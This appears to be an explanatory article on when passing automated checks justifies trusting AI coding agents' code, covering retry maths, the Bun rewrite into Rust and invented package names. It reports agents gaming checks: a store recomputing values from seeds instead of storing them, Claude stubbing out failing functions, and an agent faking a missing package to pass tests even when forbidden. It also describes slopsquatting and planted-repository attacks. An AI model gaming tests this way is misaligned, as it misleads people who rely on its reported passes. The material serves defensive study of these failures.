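# When passing automated checks justifies trusting an AI agent's code

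## What a passed check tells you

An AI coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands repeatedly until it judges its task finished. An automated check is any program that accepts or rejects code without human judgement, such as a compiler or a test suite. Agents now routinely write, debug and reorganise 10,000 to 100,000 lines of code, according to *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). Few people will read that much code line by line before using it, so they often decide whether to accept it based on the checks it has passed. How far passing a check justifies trusting the code depends on how often wrong code passes, how often the agent writes correct code in the first place, and how many attempts it had.

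### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program on the user's machine sends the model the request and a list of tools, one of which runs shell commands. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times in a single turn. The turn ends when the model replies with a message instead of requesting another tool, whether or not any test has passed.

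Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, runs on the same kind of loop. For a request to fix failing tests, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six steps: run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the suite again. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent by default stops when it judges the task complete or needs more context. Anthropic's *Best practices* advises users to supply a check that returns a pass or a fail, because otherwise "looks done" is the only signal. A user can also turn the check into a gate, a script that keeps the turn from ending until the check passes, but Claude Code ends the turn anyway after the script has blocked it from ending eight times in a row.

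A check therefore guides the agent as it writes code, and people later treat a pass as evidence that the code is right. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, and colleagues see a problem with using a check for both. Code that an agent has repeatedly revised against one evaluator comes to fit that evaluator, but it may not fit its purpose.

### One wrong function, four checks

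Suppose an agent has to work out how many pages a shop's website needs to list its products. It writes this, in the language Python:

```python
def page_count(items: int, per_page: int) -> int:
    """How many pages it takes to show all the items."""
    return items // per_page + 1
```

The double slash divides and drops the remainder. With 25 items and ten per page, it gives 2, and the added 1 makes room for the five left over, so the answer of 3 is right. With 20 items, nothing is left over, but the function still adds 1, so the shop gets an empty third page.

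| Check | What it examines | A slip it would catch here | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Whether the text follows the grammar of the language, so that the computer can translate it into something it can run | A missing bracket | Accepts |
| Type checker | Whether the kinds of value (whole numbers, text, lists) fit together | A single slash, which gives 2.5 where the first line promises a whole number | Accepts |
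| Linter | Patterns in the text that often go with mistakes or poor style | A variable that the function sets and never uses | Accepts |
| Unit tests | The results on inputs that the author of the tests chose | Any wrong result on one of those inputs | Depends on the inputs |

In some languages, such as Rust, the compiler also checks types. The first three checks never run the function and have no information about how many pages 20 items should take. Only the tests can expose this mistake, and only with the right inputs. Tests with 7 or 25 items pass, but a test with 20 fails because the function returns 3 instead of 2. With ten items per page, the function is wrong for one item count in ten, so five tests with randomly chosen counts would all miss the mistake 59% of the time. It takes 29 such tests to reduce the chance of missing it to below 5%.

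A *specification* is a statement of what the code should do, in prose, tests or logic. Here it is the sentence in quotation marks under the function's name. An *oracle* is whatever determines whether a program's output on a given input is right. In a unit test, it is usually the expected answer that the author typed in. A *false pass* occurs when a check accepts wrong code, as the tests with 25 and 7 items do. A *false rejection* occurs when a check rejects correct code. For example, the specification doesn't define what should happen when the shop has no products. Zero pages would be sensible, and so would one page with a notice that there are no products. If the owner is happy with zero and a test requires one, the test rejects a correct function.

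More tests help, but most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) gave the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. It has 2^54 possible pairs of inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will carry out a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so people want every one to be right. Dijkstra concluded that people can use testing to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence".

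Hillel Wayne's essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the remark has exceptions. If a function has finitely many inputs, a tester can in principle try them all. An adder for 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 input pairs, which would take a few seconds to test even at the speed of Dijkstra's circuit. If the shop never lists more than 10,000 products and always shows ten to a page, 10,001 tests cover every input `page_count` will receive. But those tests need 10,001 correct answers to compare against, and if a second function supplies them, somebody has to trust that function. Dijkstra proposed reasoning from the program's structure instead. This is the idea behind formal proof, a machine-checked argument that covers every input in a stated range.

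### A key-value store that became six times faster

A key-value store is a simple database in which a program saves a value under a key and later uses the key to get it back. Testing one looks easy, because the store must return exactly the bytes last saved under a key. That was one reason Liu and colleagues chose key-value stores for Jitskit, a group of agents that work together to write a store from scratch, test it for correctness and speed, and revise it.

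During the development of Jitskit, one run went through about twelve versions without progress and then reported a roughly sixfold jump in throughput, the number of operations per second. The jump surprised a human reviewer, who opened the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values. The test data came from YCSB, a standard database benchmark, which computes each value from the key and a small seed. The new version stored only a 16-byte seed per key and recomputed the value on every read. On the paper's main YCSB load, 250 million values of 100 bytes, this would reduce the stored data from 25 GB to roughly 4 GB, small enough to fit in memory and avoid slow disk access. The store still returned the correct bytes, so the correctness checks passed.

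Stoica, an author of that paper, has since told the story on stage. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) reports a version in which the agent had simply stopped storing data. In the paper's account, the agent still kept the seeds, but a customer would hardly care about the difference, because a seed can't regenerate an invoice or a photograph.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* uses the case to distinguish two gaps that a test suite can miss. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. Nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, because any engineer would take that for granted. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions assumed in checking (the "model" here, not an AI model) and those met in use. The benchmark's values followed a formula, unlike those of real customers.

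Closing one gap would have left the other open. If the engineers had written down the missing requirement but kept the predictable values, the test still could not have distinguished a store that keeps values from one that recomputes them. If they had made the values unpredictable without adding the requirement, this shortcut would have failed, but the written specification would still have allowed other ways of losing data. Liu and colleagues mostly recommend changing the tests. They would put fresh hidden randomness into the values on each run and add tests that restart the store or limit its memory, so that only a store that holds the data can pass. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* would also put the requirement itself in writing.

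In a third, more ordinary failure, which Stoica and colleagues call the evaluation gap, the code breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions and the check misses it. All three failures occur in `page_count`. The empty third page is an evaluation gap, because the specification is clear about 20 items but the tests didn't try that number. The shop with no products is a requirement gap. There is a model gap if a settings form lets somebody enter zero items per page, because the test writer never imagined that input and the function crashes when it divides by zero.

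The other stores that Jitskit produced show how much a short test can miss. Each speed measurement lasted 30 seconds, which was too short for anything to fill up, so none of the designs reclaimed the space used by old data. Several would later hit a fixed limit and abort. One read-heavy design drops writes once a search for a free slot runs past 64 places, with a comment in the code that this "should be extremely rare". Tests can also miss rare faults if they make too few observations. In one run, the tests exposed a fault that returned half-written data about once in 225 million reads, but only because the suite made up to a billion observations. A suite of a million reads would have missed it more than 99% of the time.

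Human programmers also work from incomplete specifications. Stoica and colleagues argue that people use their experience and knowledge of the customer to fill in much of what is missing, while an agent may lack that context, and it tries variations far faster and gets a score for each. An agent need not be deceitful to pass the checks with code that misses an unwritten requirement, though researchers have also measured agents passing tests by means that plainly do not do the task. Adding automated reviewers has limited value because reviewers who work from the same incomplete requirements can overlook the same omission. Even a formal proof closes neither gap, because it establishes only that the code meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* accepts that people can close both gaps in small, bounded cases such as an 8-bit adder. This applies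 only to the adder's arithmetic, since its timing and power consumption would need their own requirements.

### How far a pass should raise confidence

Let *b* be the chance that wrong code passes, whichever of these failures causes it, and let *s* be the share of tasks that the agent solves correctly. Assume for now that correct code always passes and that the agent gets one try at each task.

Take 1,000 tasks and an agent that solves 600 of them, so *s* = 0.6. All 600 correct solutions pass. If half of the wrong ones pass too (*b* = 0.5), another 200 join them, and 600 of the 800 passing solutions are correct, or 75%. With a stricter check that passes only one wrong solution in ten (*b* = 0.1), 40 wrong ones get through, and 600 out of 640 is 94%. In general:

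share of passing code that is correct = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

The same rule is easier to remember in odds. Before the check, the odds that the code is correct are *s* to 1 − *s*, here 3 to 2. A pass multiplies the second number by *b*, so the odds become 15 to 1 if *b* is 0.1, become 3 to 1 if *b* is 0.5, and stay the same if *b* is 1. For the mistake in `page_count`, *b* is 1 for the compiler, the type checker and the linter because all three accept it every time. Their approval is therefore no evidence against that mistake, though it is evidence against a missing bracket.

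The agent's skill matters as much as the check. If an agent solves 90% of its tasks, code that passes the lax check (*b* = 0.5) is 95% likely to be correct, slightly more than code from the 60% agent that passes the strict check. If an agent solves 30%, code that passes the strict check is only 81% likely to be correct. A pass on the same test suite therefore justifies less trust when the work is harder and the agent succeeds less often.

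The miss rates of two checks can be multiplied only if the checks fail independently. If each passes half of all wrong code and their misses are unrelated, a quarter of wrong code passes both, and confidence in the code rises from 75% after one check to 86% after both. If the second check misses exactly what the first one misses, it adds nothing. Two test suites written from the same faulty specification would come close to this.

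An estimate of *b* also depends on what counts as "wrong". The chance of a false pass can look small when code is judged against the written requirements, but judging it against what the customer wanted adds the requirement gap and the model gap. The sixfold speed-up would then count as a false pass, which no amount of extra testing on the same predictable data could have prevented.

The chance that every change is correct falls as changes accumulate. Dijkstra noted that if each part of a program is correct with probability *p*, a program of *N* parts is correct with probability roughly *p* to the power *N*. If errors are independent, ten changes that each have a 94% (more exactly 93.75%) chance of being correct have only about a 52% chance of all being correct.

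### What retries do to the figure

An agent in a loop does not get one try. When a version fails the tests, the agent revises it and runs them again. Suppose it may do this up to *k* times on the tasks that it cannot solve. Each wrong version passes with probability *b*, so all *k* fail with probability (1 − *b*)^*k*, and the chance that some wrong version gets through is

1 − (1 − *b*)^*k*

This replaces *b* in the formula. With *b* = 0.1 and ten tries, it is 0.65. About 260 of the 400 tasks that the agent cannot solve now end in a pass, up from 40, and the 94% falls to about 70%. With eight tries, the number of blocks that Claude Code's gate allows, the figure is 72%. But an agent can run the tests many times within a turn before it reaches the gate, so the real number of tries may be much higher.

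The table gives the share of passing code that is correct when *s* = 0.6.

| Tries allowed | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 94% | 99% |
| 3 | 63% | 85% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 70% | 94% |
| 50 | 60% | 60% | 79% |

With enough tries, every column falls to 60%, the share of tasks the agent solves anyway, and a pass then gives no information. To keep the 94% over ten tries, a check has to be about ten times as strict as for one try. Fifty tries is also plausible. Jitskit ran for 50 rounds on each specification, and one full run took under 12 hours and cost $79.

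Retries also help, since a third attempt may solve a task that the first did not. In the calculation, *s* includes every task the agent eventually solves, and only the remaining tasks are examined further. This slightly favors the agent, because on a solvable task a wrong version might pass the checks first and end the search.

The fall to 70% also assumes that the tries are independent, and real tries aren't. An agent that submits the same mistaken idea ten times has in effect tried once, so the figure falls less. Uneven tests can have a similar effect. Suppose that a tenth of the unsolvable tasks have tests that accept anything, and that the tests for the rest reject all wrong code. Then *b* is still 0.1 on average, but ten tries let through no more wrong code than one does, and the figure stays at 94%. Feedback can have the opposite effect. The agent reads each failure and fits the next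 version to it, so its tenth wrong version may be much more likely to pass than its first. In that case, the figure falls below 70%.

Experiments that draw repeated answers from language models support the general trend. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had models of that time retry programming problems until an answer passed human-written tests. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, which left the hard ones, where a pass was more likely to be false. When the experimenters penalized false passes, further attempts by weaker models soon did more harm than good. Many of the false passes came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so real test suites do seem to be uneven in the way just described. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) drops the assumption of independence. It uses a pilot run to estimate how correlated errors are, and uses that estimate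 to decide how many attempts are worth making. This is a better guide for choosing a retry limit than the table above, whose accuracy depends on a single value of *b*.

The remaining assumption, that correct code always passes, fails in practice too. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), another study of repeated attempts, reports that software tests can both pass wrong code and reject correct code. If the strict check also rejected a fifth of all correct code, the share of passing code that is correct would fall only from 94% to 92% for a single attempt. A false rejection can do more damage in a loop, because the agent responds to it. Suppose the agent has written `page_count` correctly, so that a shop with no products gets zero pages as its owner wants, but a mistaken test requires one page. The agent sees the failure, edits the function and reruns the tests, and the version that finally passes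 is wrong.

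## The rewrite of Bun in Rust: compilers, type checkers and linters

Bun is a program that runs, packages and tests software written in JavaScript and TypeScript. It gets over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Anthropic's model Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. Sumner read a lot of the new code, but the change added about a million lines, and he relied mainly on tests and AI reviewers when he accepted it.

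The fullest account of the rewrite is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the model looking good.

### Eleven days in May

In Zig, programmers must free each piece of memory when the program has finished with it. Bun's developers kept getting this wrong by using memory after freeing it, freeing it twice, or never freeing it (a leak). Rust's compiler prevents many of these mistakes, either by rejecting the faulty code or by adding the code that frees the memory, which is why Sumner wanted to switch.

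Bun's existing test suite is written in TypeScript and runs Bun from the outside, so it could test both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million comparisons. The team ran it on every change with a tool that reports memory misuse while the program runs. Sumner says the team also fuzzed Bun around the clock, running it on generated inputs to look for crashes. Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, disputes this. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) recalls Bun's developers telling his team on calls that they fuzzed nothing.

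Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies ran at once, and the whole job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

The compiler reported about 16,000 errors at first, and the agents used them as a to-do list. After they had fixed them all, Bun still crashed immediately on starting. The agents fixed that and then many of the failing tests, but when the full suite first ran on the project's build servers, 972 of roughly 4,170 test files failed, even though all of the code compiled.

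The failures fell to 23 files in two days. By May 14, every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner had confirmed that the tests were really running. He merged the port that day but was not yet confident enough to release it. The first stable version, Bun 1.4, came out on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge (Willison, 2026).

In his post of July 8, Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and says the team has fixed them all. Early builds were already in use by then, and Claude Code had run on the port since June 17. He describes four of them:

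| How the two versions differed | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it. Rust's `debug_assert!` vanishes from release builds, along with that code. | The vanished code updated a list of files, so live reloading broke in some React projects. |
| A Zig helper ignored a leftover odd byte. Its Rust replacement stops the program. | Reading some text with an odd number of bytes crashed Bun. |
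| The Zig code used a block size of 2,048. The port had a placeholder of 64. | The limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit it. |
| Zig processed color codes in a message before inserting values. The Rust function did so afterwards. | The package `oxfmt` appeared on screen as `oxfmtr`. |

All four mistakes compiled and passed the tests. The specification was clear, since the Rust version was supposed to behave like the Zig one. These are evaluation gaps, because the tests did not cover the cases where the two behaved differently.

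### What Rust's compiler guarantees

The compiler first checks types, so it refuses, for example, to pass text to a function that expects a whole number.

The compiler then applies the rules of ownership, which determine when the program frees memory. Each value has one owner, usually a variable. Passing the value to a function transfers ownership to the function, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. Simple values such as whole numbers are exempt because the program copies them. When the owner goes out of scope, usually at the end of the block of code that created it, the program automatically frees the value exactly once.

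Code can also borrow a value through a reference, without owning it. A reference may not outlast the value it refers to. At any moment a value can have several references that only read it or a single one that can change it, but not both. The compiler rejects this fragment:

```rust
let name = String::from("Ada");
let borrowed = &name;
drop(name);              // would free the text
println!("{borrowed}");  // would then read freed memory
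```

In Zig, the equivalent code can compile and fail only when it runs, so a test catches the mistake only by running that line under the conditions that make it fail. Rust's compiler rules out the mistake for every input. In the earlier formula, the chance *b* that this kind of wrong code passes is therefore zero, and retries don't raise it, as long as the compiler is correct and the code stays within the part of the language that these rules fully cover.

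The Rust compiler does not reject memory leaks, because a program that never frees a value breaks none of its rules. In a comment quoted in The Register's *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*, Sumner acknowledged that leaks from holding references too long "are still on us". The team looked for them with LeakSanitizer, a tool that lists memory a program has failed to free. One leak had left about 3 MB unfreed every time Bun packaged a project. After 2,000 builds in one process, the last Zig version used 6,745 MB and the repaired Rust version used 609 MB.

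The guarantees also don't cover whether the program does what it is meant to do. A Rust version of `page_count` would still give the shop an empty third page for 20 items, even with correct types and all its memory freed on time.

### What an `unsafe` block exempts

Rust allows operations that the compiler can't check, such as calling a library written in C, only in code marked `unsafe`. This code can also follow a raw pointer (a memory address with no guarantee that anything valid is there), call functions marked unsafe, change global variables, and do a few similar things. The compiler still checks types and borrowing in this code, but the programmer is responsible for making sure the extra operations are safe.

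Sumner reports that about 27,000 of the port's 780,000 lines (about 3.5%) are in `unsafe` blocks. Most of these blocks are a single line, often a call to a C library. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 uses of `unsafe` and estimated that the team could replace about 9,300 of them with safe code.

The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* argues that the `unsafe` keyword makes faults easier to trace because it isolates the code that probably caused them. But a fault in that code can cause errors well beyond the marked lines. Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* describes a bug report about `PathString`, a type in the port that holds a file path. A caller could create a `PathString` from a block of text, free the text, then ask for the path and get a reference to freed memory, all without writing `unsafe`. The compiler allowed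 this because an `unsafe` block inside `PathString` assumed that the text would still exist, but nothing required callers to keep it in memory. Rust programmers call such code *unsound*. The audit found other safe functions with faults of this kind and put fixing them first on its list.

Another bug appeared where Bun passes a connection to a C library to close. The library keeps the connection's address and finishes closing it a moment later, but Rust's automatic cleanup had already freed the memory. The code compiled because the compiler doesn't check what the C library does with an address. One of the AI reviewers caught the bug before the merge. That reviewer saw only the change, without the reasoning of the Claude that wrote it, and was told to assume the code was wrong.

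Broken promises can even make the compiler produce wrong machine code. If code has the only reference that can change an object, the compiler may read a field once and reuse the value, because nothing else should be able to change it. But in Bun, such code can call a user's JavaScript, which can call back into Bun and change the same object, leaving the reused value out of date. GitHub user michaellady (2026), who studied the merged change with AI help, reports in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* that the project's own audit started with 277 suspicious places and confirmed 23 such faults by examining the machine code. By michaellady's count, the team fixed 22 before merging and missed one.

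Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs slowly and checks for violations of the language's rules, can find some of these faults, and Bun now uses it on a growing part of the code. According to the Rust project's documentation, Miri checks only the particular runs it is given. If it finds a violation, the code is definitely unsound, but a clean run may only mean that nobody tried the input that triggers the fault. Miri would have missed the `PathString` fault unless somebody wrote a test that freed the text first. A commenter on Hacker News argued that such faults are reasonable in the first stage of a port, provided the team goes back and removes them. That is a fair defense of merging the port, but it also means that compiling successfully guaranteed less in May than it would for code with little or no `unsafe`.

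### Types that catch more

How much a type checker catches depends partly on how much the programmer puts into the types. Suppose a program resizes photographs and should make one 800 pixels wide and 600 high:

```rust
fn resize(width: u32, height: u32) { /* ... */ }

resize(600, 800);   // accepted, but the wrong way round
```

The type `u32` means a whole number that is not negative. Both arguments fit, so the compiler accepts the call and the photograph comes out tall and thin. Now give each measurement a type of its own:

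```rust
struct Width(u32);
struct Height(u32);

fn resize(width: Width, height: Height) { /* ... */ }

resize(Height(600), Width(800));   // rejected: the types are swapped
```

The compiler now rejects swapped arguments anywhere in the program. It would still accept `resize(Width(600), Height(800))`, where the labels are on the wrong numbers. That mistake can happen only in the few places where the program first labels a number, and a person can check those more easily than hundreds of calls.

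The same method closes one of the gaps in `page_count`. Rust has a type for whole numbers that cannot be zero. If `per_page` has that type, the settings form's code must handle a zero before it can call the function, and the division can no longer crash.

### How many real bugs these checks catch

The best-known measurement of how many bugs type checkers catch predates coding agents. In *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Zheng Gao, Christian Bird and Earl Barr studied 400 bugs that people had fixed in public JavaScript projects. JavaScript doesn't require type declarations, so they added them to the code as it stood before each fix, then ran two type checkers, Flow and TypeScript. Each would have caught 15% of the bugs.

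If a type checker caught the same share of an agent's wrong solutions, *b* would be 0.85. For the agent that solves 60% of its tasks, a pass would raise confidence from 60% to only 64%. The true figure for agents could be much higher or lower. The bugs in the study had survived the programmers' own testing, so they exclude the many type errors that programmers notice within minutes. Agents make those errors too, including 16,000 in the Bun rewrite. But an agent that can run the compiler fixes them before it finishes, so the code that a person must decide whether to accept contains only the remaining mistakes, which in Bun included all 19 regressions.

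A type checker helps only if somebody runs it. Bun normally strips the types out of TypeScript before running it, so a program full of type errors can start and appear to work. In *Bun v1.4.3*, Sumner (2026) announced a built-in type checker and an option to run it before the program starts. The new checker took 1.75 seconds to check the 10,947 files of the code editor VS Code, compared with 12.58 seconds for the standard TypeScript checker at its default settings. That is fast enough for an agent to check types after every edit.

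A linter catches a mistake only if somebody has written a rule for it. Clippy, the standard linter for Rust, has an optional rule against code inside `debug_assert!` that can change its arguments. It would probably have flagged the line that broke live reloading. No general rule could have caught the wrong block size, which should have been 2,048, though a simple search for comments containing "stand-in" would have found it. Linters also flag harmless code. Clippy can flag every place where a program would stop if a value were missing, even though in many of those places the value is never missing. A clean report therefore rules out the patterns that have rules and is only weak evidence about everything else.

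### Silencing the check

An agent told to make code compile can remove the code that causes errors instead of fixing it. When Sumner asked for every part of Bun to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with *stubs*, placeholders that compile but do nothing useful. It also began writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behavior stopped within hours.

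Most languages offer easier ways to silence a check, and most also have a setting that forbids them:

| Language | Ways to silence the check | Ways to forbid this |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | The type `any`, which fits everything; the comment `@ts-ignore` | The linter rules `no-explicit-any` and `ban-ts-comment` |
| Python | The type `Any`; the comment `# type: ignore` | The setting `disallow_any_explicit` in the type checker mypy; linter rules against blanket ignore comments |
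| Rust | `unsafe` blocks; `todo!()`, which fits any type and crashes when reached; `#[allow(...)]`, which turns off a warning | `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`; Clippy's rule against `todo!()`; setting rules to `forbid`, which `#[allow(...)]` cannot override |

These settings are useful only if the agent can't edit them, or if a person reviews every change to them. Sumner came to a similar view about the tests that used up memory and disk space. They needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system enforce limits. A project like Bun can't forbid `unsafe` altogether because it depends on C libraries, but it can count the uses, as the audit did with a single search command, and reject any change that raises the number unless a person approves it.

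Counting markers of unfinished work misses any placeholder that looks like ordinary code. During the port, agents marked unfinished work with `todo!()`, and michaellady found none of those markers in the merged version. The placeholder block size of 64 was still there, because it was a valid number of the right type.

### Why a port is easier to trust than new software

Kelley objects that Sumner trusted the wrong evidence, and asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the test suite was good enough to justify trusting a million new lines. The 19 regressions support his objection. So does the fact that the old bugs were often memory faults, which the same tests could miss again inside `unsafe` blocks. But a port has to meet a lower standard than new software, because it can keep the old bugs and still be as good as what users already have. The tests had to detect differences from the Zig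 version, and the compiler could prevent many of the memory faults that the tests had missed.

The old program also supplies the correct answers that tests need. It can produce them for any input, and years of use have given people reason to trust most of them. It also covers much of the requirement gap, because the new program has to match the old one even where nobody wrote the requirement down. For example, if an old database kept its customers' data, its replacement must too.

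Bun's rewrite made only partial use of the Zig version as a reference. Claude's reviewers compared the Zig and Rust source code file by file, but michaellady found that the automated workflow never ran both programs on the same new inputs to compare the results, a method called differential testing. *An x86-64 backend for raven-uxn* (Keeter, 2026) describes a smaller example. Keeter had written the same simulated processor in Rust and then in assembly language, and found lingering bugs in the assembly version only after adding a fuzzer that compared the two. After the merge, Bun's team fuzzed its parsers, the parts that read source code and data files, and 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes. A fuzzer on its own mostly detects crashes, but running the Zig version on the same inputs could also have revealed wrong answers.

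Outside users made such comparisons themselves. Engineers at Prisma, a company that hosts applications on Bun, had trouble with a memory leak and with database connections that never recovered after a pause. For the leak, they cited a single script run on both versions. Sumner quotes one of them saying the Rust version handled the same failures "perfectly". This is good evidence about those two faults, but little evidence about the rest of Bun.

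The old behavior isn't always correct, either. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required it to report an error instead of crashing. The Rust version uses less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. This was a false rejection, and the team adjusted the depth in such tests in the last two days before the merge. Sumner's statement that nobody skipped or deleted a test is consistent with this, but a reader could easily take it to mean that nobody changed one. This change was justified, but an agent could make a similar-looking edit just to make a failing test pass. Somebody therefore has to read the changes to the tests, even when nobody can read all the code.

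Comparison with the old program also cannot check features that the old program lacked. In September, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) announced that Bun's web server could now use HTTP/2, a newer version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. The Zig server has no HTTP/2 responses to compare against, so the team needs to check this feature using the protocol's published standard, other servers that implement it, and new tests.

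## Invented package names that reach the installer

Bun can install *packages*, software that other people have published for reuse. Most JavaScript packages come from a public registry called npm, and most Python packages from one called PyPI. To use a package, an agent has to name it, and language models sometimes make names up. The installer reports an error if no package exists under the made-up name, but if an attacker has published one, the program can pass every check while it steals passwords.

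### How an invented name starts to pass

Suppose an agent has to save the shop's invoices as PDF files. It writes an import, the line that loads a package, with a made-up name. Then it runs the installer, which downloads whatever the registry has under that name. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads, as Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. An attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish packages under them. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined *slopsquatting* for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

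The attacker's package can also do what the agent expects, for example by including a copy of a genuine PDF package. The agent's code is the same in both columns of this table:

| Check | Nobody has registered the name | An attacker has, and the package makes PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Python's syntax check | Accepts | Accepts |
| Type checker | Reports that it can't find the package | Accepts, if the package declares its types |
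| Linter | Depends on its rules | Accepts |
| Installer | Stops with an error | Installs the package |
| Tests that make a PDF | Fail at the import | Pass |

In the earlier formula, the installer's *b* for this mistake rises from 0 to 1 when the attacker registers the name. The tests compare the PDF with the expected one, but none checks whether the package accesses the shop's passwords. Running the tests may itself cause the damage, because a package's code can run when a program imports it. The code can also run earlier, during installation.

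Retries can make invented package names more dangerous. An unregistered name is harmless because the installation fails, but an agent that responds by guessing another name may keep going until it installs a package that exists. A careful agent would search for a real package instead.

An agent can also get past the error without installing a package. For *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built small projects that needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get. An agent running the model Qwen3.5 Plus made the tests pass in all 16 runs, typically by writing a stand-in for the package. It still did so in 15 of 24 runs when its instructions forbade it. Matter also wrote a simpler agent that had both the rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Neither of the two models run in that agent cheated in any of 16 runs. The missing packages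 were supposedly private, not invented by the model, but an agent faces much the same choice when a package does not exist.

### How often models invent names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the best-known measurement of invented package names in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript. Few samples included an install command, so they also asked each model which packages its code and the task required. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those names matched nothing in the registries. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

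An attacker gains most from names that recur. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name recurred in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. However, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

Those models are old. The best of them was GPT-4 Turbo, and many of the open ones were small enough to run on a home computer. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' models.

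Invented package names are hard to count accurately because the name in an import line can differ from the name to install. For example, programs that use the package scikit-learn import it as `sklearn`. Churilov's earlier versions counted many such correct imports as inventions. Fixing that and some smaller errors lowered every model's measured rate by about a fifth.

### Agents that can look names up

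In both studies the models answered from memory. An agent can query the registry first, and the usual install command often does this automatically. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave 60 small tasks to Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and to another agent, OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly added packages with commands that look up the latest release, and none of their 61 valid runs declared an outdated version. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, has no such command, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory, and all 60 runs used outdated versions.

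This is encouraging, but Sharma and colleagues measured outdated versions, not invented names. They also built the tasks around the most downloaded packages, which a model is least likely to get wrong. None of these studies gives an invention rate for current agents that can search a registry, so it would be a mistake to apply the 5% to them or assume their rate is zero.

Other experiments suggest that lookup helps only partly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval, which adds looked-up information to the model's prompt. The rate of invented Python names fell from 24.7% to 11.5% on average over eight models, some of them very small. Agents also don't always look up a name before acting on it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) asked coding assistants to download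 popular projects from GitHub by name. Although the assistants could run commands, they fetched a copy planted under a wrong address in 7 to 20 of 20 runs, depending on the product. The researchers had chosen addresses that models were likely to invent, so these figures show what a prepared attacker could achieve rather than an everyday error rate.

### Forty suggestions

Even a small invention rate matters because an agent names many packages. The formula for retries applies here too. If the invention rate is *r* and the agent makes *n* independent suggestions, the chance of at least one invention is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. Over 40 suggestions, a rate of 0.2% gives about an 8% chance, and a rate of 5% gives about 87%. These rates are illustrative; the higher is close to what Churilov found for models answering from memory, and the lower is a guess at what an agent with good lookup might manage.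 Real suggestions are also not independent. A project that reuses the same ten well-known packages gives the model fewer chances to invent a name than 40 independent suggestions would.

An invented name does harm only if somebody has registered it. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names and found that 25, about 1%, had been registered within roughly six months. If 1% of inventions hit a registered name, the chance of at least one hit in 40 suggestions is about 2% at the higher invention rate and under 0.1% at the lower one, compared with 87% and 8% for at least one invention of any kind. In a thousand such projects, about 20 would hit a registered name at the higher rate and about one at the lower. Most owners of these names may be harmless, but an attacker would choose the names that models suggest most often, so the average could understate the risk.

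### Demonstrations and attacks

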